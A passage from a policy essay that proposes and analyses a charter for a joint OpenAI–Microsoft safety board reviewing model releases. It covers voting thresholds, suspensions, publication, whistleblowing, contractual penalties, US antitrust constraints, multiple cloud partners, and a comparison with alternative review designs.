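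OpenAI would probably worry most about leaks. A stolen copy of the weights would be a disaster, but outside members don't need a copy. They can test the model on the companies' servers, with every query logged. An academic with no company to run is also a smaller commercial risk to OpenAI than a Microsoft employee whose colleagues are building a competing model. The board's staff could therefore hold OpenAI's most sensitive evidence and show Microsoft's members only the parts that bear on risk. A determined member could still leak information despite these measures, but so could the companies' own staff.

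### How the board decides

> 6. A release needs the consent of OpenAI's members, Microsoft's members and at least three of the five outside members. A tie, an absence or a missed deadline does not count as consent. A company that refuses must give a safety reason in writing. If it doesn't, four outside members can set aside the refusal.

The separate counts matter because if all nine members voted together, five votes would pass a release, and the four company members would need to persuade only one outsider. Under this clause they would need to persuade three. That addresses the main weakness of dual approval, which is that both companies may accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. The last sentence of the clause is meant to stop Microsoft from delaying OpenAI's products to help its own.

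Schuett and colleagues warn that a board that needs too large a majority may be biased towards inaction. Delay can also do harm, for instance when a new model would help hospitals find flaws in their software. The board should therefore have to vote within 20 working days of receiving a complete file, and explain what would lead it to reverse any refusal. If it misses the deadline, the directors of both companies are told, but deployment still has to wait for the vote. Developers may already let the US government examine some models for 30 days, so four weeks is not very long by comparison, and the two reviews could run at the same time.

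> 7. The chair, who is an outside member, can suspend a released model or feature for up to 72 hours. The full board must meet in that time to extend or end the suspension. An urgent fix that only reduces risk can go out at once if the board's staff agree, and the board reviews it within a week.

This clause lets the board help respond to a danger that users discover after a release. An emergency power could allow one person to cut off a bank or a hospital by mistake. Suspending a single feature would usually be enough, and the time limit restricts how long a bad judgement stays in effect. The exception for urgent fixes requires the staff's agreement because almost any update can be called a fix, which leaves the exception open to abuse.

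### Records, reports and publication

> 8. Each member writes down their view before the discussion. The board then records its decision, conditions and reasons separately for each model, feature and use.

A separate record for each item would make it much harder to confuse one approval with three. Having members write down their views before discussion should also stop them from simply following the most confident speaker, though it may not reduce their bias towards their employers. Fear of lawsuits will probably make members write more blandly, so each should also have to give a numerical estimate of the probability of serious harm, which is harder to make vague.

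> 9. The trust employs the board's secretary, who sends each decision to every director of both companies within one working day. The outside members meet each company's directors twice a year without executives present.

Under this clause, OpenAI's directors would hear the joint board's decision from someone who doesn't work for Sam Altman. An honest executive loses nothing when the directors receive the same decision from someone else, though executives may complain that it undermines them. Both companies' directors would need only the decision and the reasons for it, since the full file would show Microsoft's directors too much about an unreleased product.

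> 10. Anyone who works for either company may report a concern to the outside members in confidence. No employment or confidentiality agreement can forbid this, and neither company may punish it.

One of Boeing's authorised representatives was right about MCAS, but nobody outside the company heard his concerns. Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could be a good contact point for whistleblowers because it can keep dangerous information confidential. They add that employees must know about the board and trust it, and that a badly run one "could easily make things worse". Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with grudges, and the staff will spend time on them. A whistleblowing clause would matter most at Microsoft, whose employees may not have the protection that California gives some OpenAI employees.

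> 11. On the day of a release, the board publishes its votes, conditions, reasons and any dissent. If it refuses a release, it publishes the refusal within six months. The chair may withhold details that would help someone cause harm or copy the model.

Without publication, customers and governments would have to take the companies' word that a review took place. The Oversight Board's charter similarly commits it to explaining its reasoning to the public. Dissents are especially useful because they show which risks the board argued about and let people check later who was right. The board should name dissenters who are outside members but not those who are company employees, because employees have careers to protect. Investors might react badly to a published refusal, which is one reason to allow six months for publication.

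### Penalties for going round the board

> 12. Microsoft's licence to a covered model starts only when the board approves it, and OpenAI may not sell the model before then. A company that breaks this rule pays an agreed sum to the trust, which can enforce the charter in court. Changes to the charter need the outside members' consent. Either company must give a year's public notice before it leaves.

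A penalty deters a company only if its amount multiplied by the chance of discovery exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. If releasing a model a month early is worth $60 million and the chance of discovery is one in three, the penalty has to be more than $180 million. But American courts generally won't enforce a sum meant to punish a breach rather than compensate for it. The agreed sum would have to be a reasonable estimate of the damage, which is hard to calculate when a test does no visible harm.

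The licence rule may therefore deter Microsoft more. If Microsoft used OpenAI's property without a licence, a judge could order it to stop. The trust needs its own right to sue because OpenAI may not want to take its largest cloud supplier to court.

The companies could set their deployment software to block outside access to a covered model until the board's secretary enters an approval code. Microsoft's engineers could override the block on their own servers, but they would have to do it deliberately and would leave a record.

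Requiring public notice prevents the companies from letting the board lapse without telling anyone. Meta accepted a similar constraint on its Oversight Board, whose charter can be changed only with the consent of Meta, most of the trustees and most of the board's members.

### The India test and the three features under this charter

Under the draft charter, Microsoft would have needed approval before the first person in India used GPT-4 through Bing. The scope clause covers tests of any size, so Microsoft couldn't have claimed an exemption because the test was small or the chat feature already existed. OpenAI's advice against the test would have been recorded as a refusal. Microsoft would have had no licence for the model, so going ahead would have broken a clear contract.

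Microsoft might still have gone ahead, because it held the weights and ran the servers. In that case, the employee who asked Tasha McCauley about the "breach" could have told the outside members immediately. The directors of both companies would have known within days, and Microsoft's spokesman could not later have denied the use of GPT-4 without contradicting a published record.

The joint board would have recorded a decision on each of the three GPT-4 features, and its secretary would have sent all three decisions to OpenAI's directors by the next working day. If Hagey's account is right, the record would have shown that only one feature was approved. Altman could still have told the directors that all three had passed, but they could have checked his claim against the record. If he had made an honest mistake, they could have corrected it without having to question his character.

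Some failures would remain. A named employee might read the complaints from India and decide that they didn't matter. Directors might not open the secretary's message. If every reviewer misunderstands a new kind of danger, all three groups will approve the deployment, because voting rules can't improve the science of testing. The charter also doesn't cover models during training or evaluation, when the attack on Hugging Face began. The companies could extend the board's scope to those stages, but they make decisions about them daily, and nine part-time members could not keep up.

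A strict board may also tempt companies to avoid it. They could keep a powerful model for internal use, train one to score just below a threshold, or stop asking the board about anything difficult. Companies with much weaker boards have already avoided asking them about difficult matters. Axon announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. In May 2022 Meta withdrew a request for the Oversight Board's advice on posts about the war in Ukraine, a decision the board called "disappointing", according to Axios.

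These cases suggest that weak boards also invite avoidance, because ignoring them has few consequences. Microsoft reportedly bypassed the DSB when the board had, as far as outsiders know, no penalties and no outside members. The better answer is to make the board's review quick for minor changes and to make avoidance visible. A company that keeps a model internal also gives up most of the revenue from it, which discourages that form of avoidance to some degree.

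Meta's experience is less encouraging about how much power a company will give up. It promised to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to consider broader recommendations. MediaPost reports that Meta implemented about 75% of more than 300 recommendations between 2020 and 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft would be giving up much more than Meta did, because delaying a frontier model could cost OpenAI far more than restoring a deleted post costs Meta.

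### What competition law allows

OpenAI and Microsoft are partners, but they also sell AI products to the same business customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements between competitors to limit output, without considering any justification. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) called the tension between this kind of law and cooperation on AI significant but underexplored.

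*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines the legal risks for developers that want to stop work on dangerous models. A developer that pauses alone runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement. A formal joint pause is much riskier. An arrangement is easier to defend if each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test can hold back another's product.

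A joint board differs from a pause among rivals because Microsoft licenses and hosts the models under review. Courts usually treat restrictions between a supplier and its distributor more leniently than those between competitors. OpenAI could probably make Microsoft's use of a model depend on a safety review. Letting Microsoft stop OpenAI from selling a model elsewhere would be harder to defend, because Microsoft may gain when a competing product is late.

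A court might not accept safety as a justification for limiting competition. Felstead cites a case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. He thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, which fall largely on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers would not want to spend years litigating the question.

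Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define their cooperation narrowly, limit the commercial information they exchange and keep making their own decisions. Dual approval conflicts with the last piece of advice. OpenAI and Microsoft could reduce the conflict by limiting Microsoft's veto to Azure and Microsoft's own products. The outside members' veto would still apply everywhere, under a separate contract with each company. Narrowing Microsoft's veto gives up some of the protection of a second veto, so if Microsoft refuses, the outside members should have to read its reasons and vote again before OpenAI releases the model elsewhere.

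The members also need limits on what they tell each other. They should discuss test results, vulnerabilities and safeguards, but not prices, customers or plans for later models. Release dates are harder to withhold because the board needs them to schedule its work. A company could give the date to the board's secretary, who would tell the members only the deadline for their vote. Microsoft will often know the date anyway, because in most cases it has a right to receive OpenAI's products first on Azure.

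Official guidance doesn't settle these questions. The two federal competition agencies told companies in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns, but Mondaq notes that this may not cover the timing of releases. The U.S. Department of Justice has acknowledged that withdrawing broader guidelines in 2024 left companies without guidance on working with competitors, and the agencies have asked for comments on a replacement. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

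The uncertainty seems to affect what companies do. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure what they could lawfully share, even through the Frontier Model Forum. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they included only models already on sale, and an article in Lawfare suggests that they may have feared scrutiny of anything unreleased. A joint board can't avoid the problem this way because it has to examine unreleased models.

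An antitrust exemption looks unlikely for now. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. But talking is easier to defend than jointly delaying a product, and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether coordinated rollouts need special protection.

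The companies could ask the Justice Department to review the charter before they sign it. Stanley Woodward, who heads its competition division, has said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". A favourable answer would help, but it would not bind state attorneys general or stop private parties from suing for triple damages.

### Several cloud partners

A refusal by Microsoft matters less now that OpenAI also sells through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Joins Amazon Bedrock After New Agreement With Microsoft* reports that Amazon would offer OpenAI's models, its coding assistant Codex and a service called Managed Agents. Amazon has much the same conflict of interest as Microsoft. The Next Web describes Amazon's stake in OpenAI as Amazon's largest investment in any company, and OpenAI has promised to buy two gigawatts of Amazon's computing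 capacity.

If each cloud company reviewed models separately and OpenAI could release through any that approved, it could choose the most lenient. If each company independently missed a certain hazard 20% of the time, the hazard would reach the public 20% of the time with one cloud partner, 36% with two and almost 49% with three, because one mistaken approval would be enough. If all three had to approve, the figure would fall to 0.8%, but Microsoft could then block a product that Amazon was about to sell, and three competitors would be discussing an unreleased model together.

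A better arrangement would review the model separately from the services built on it. The outside members would approve the model once for all clouds, and no cloud company could sell it without that approval. Each cloud company would then review its own service, because Managed Agents on Bedrock might have different tools and permissions from an assistant on Azure, and Amazon would know the Bedrock ones best.

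Each cloud company would also have to report a serious hazard to the outside members within a day. Those members could then warn the other companies or suspend the model everywhere without revealing one cloud company's business plans to another. Amazon would have to accept these duties in its own contract with OpenAI, since an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft can't bind it.

### Three designs compared

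OpenAI and Microsoft have at least two alternatives to reforming the joint board. They could run separate reviews and promise to share their findings, or each could agree by contract not to release a model without approval from the same outside body.

| | Reformed joint board | Separate reviews, shared findings | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release | Either company, within limits, or the outside members | Each company, for its own products | The outside body |
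| Where reviewers' conflicts come from | Four of nine members work for the companies | All reviewers work for the companies | Fees from a few developers |
| Access to the model | Direct | Direct | Whatever the contracts allow |
| Competition-law risk | Highest | Lowest, if they share only technical findings | In between |
| Adding another cloud company | Needs extra rules | Adds another review | Needs another contract |

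Separate reviews would be the easiest to start, and each company would keep control of its own releases. Their value depends on whether each company acts on its partner's warnings. Suppose again that each company independently misses a hazard 20% of the time, and that a company that finds one holds back its own product. Both miss the hazard 4% of the time, and exactly one misses it 32% of the time. If the company that missed it always acts on its partner's warning, the hazard reaches the public only 4% of the time. If it ignores one warning in four, the figure rises to 12% (4% plus a quarter of 32%). If it ignores every warning, the figure is 36%.

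Microsoft reportedly ran the test in India against OpenAI's advice and then launched Bing Chat despite another warning. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that sharing findings isn't enough when the company being warned badly wants to release the product.

An outside body would be the most independent of the three. Schuett and colleagues note that one external board could serve several companies, which would let it build expertise and spread its costs. It could apply the same standard to OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud partners, and it would suit a developer that sells through several clouds. But if it missed a hazard, the mistake could affect every company that relied on it, so the companies should keep their own reviews. The board would also need oversight, and Schuett and colleagues suggest a central organisation that supervises several such boards.

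No such body yet has the staff, the access or the companies' agreement. A reformed joint board could start sooner because Microsoft already has OpenAI's models and engineers who can test them. OpenAI and Microsoft should therefore begin with the joint board, but make its trust, outside members and staff a separate legal organisation from the start. That organisation could later sign contracts with Amazon or other developers, and the company members could give up their votes once its own staff could manage without them.
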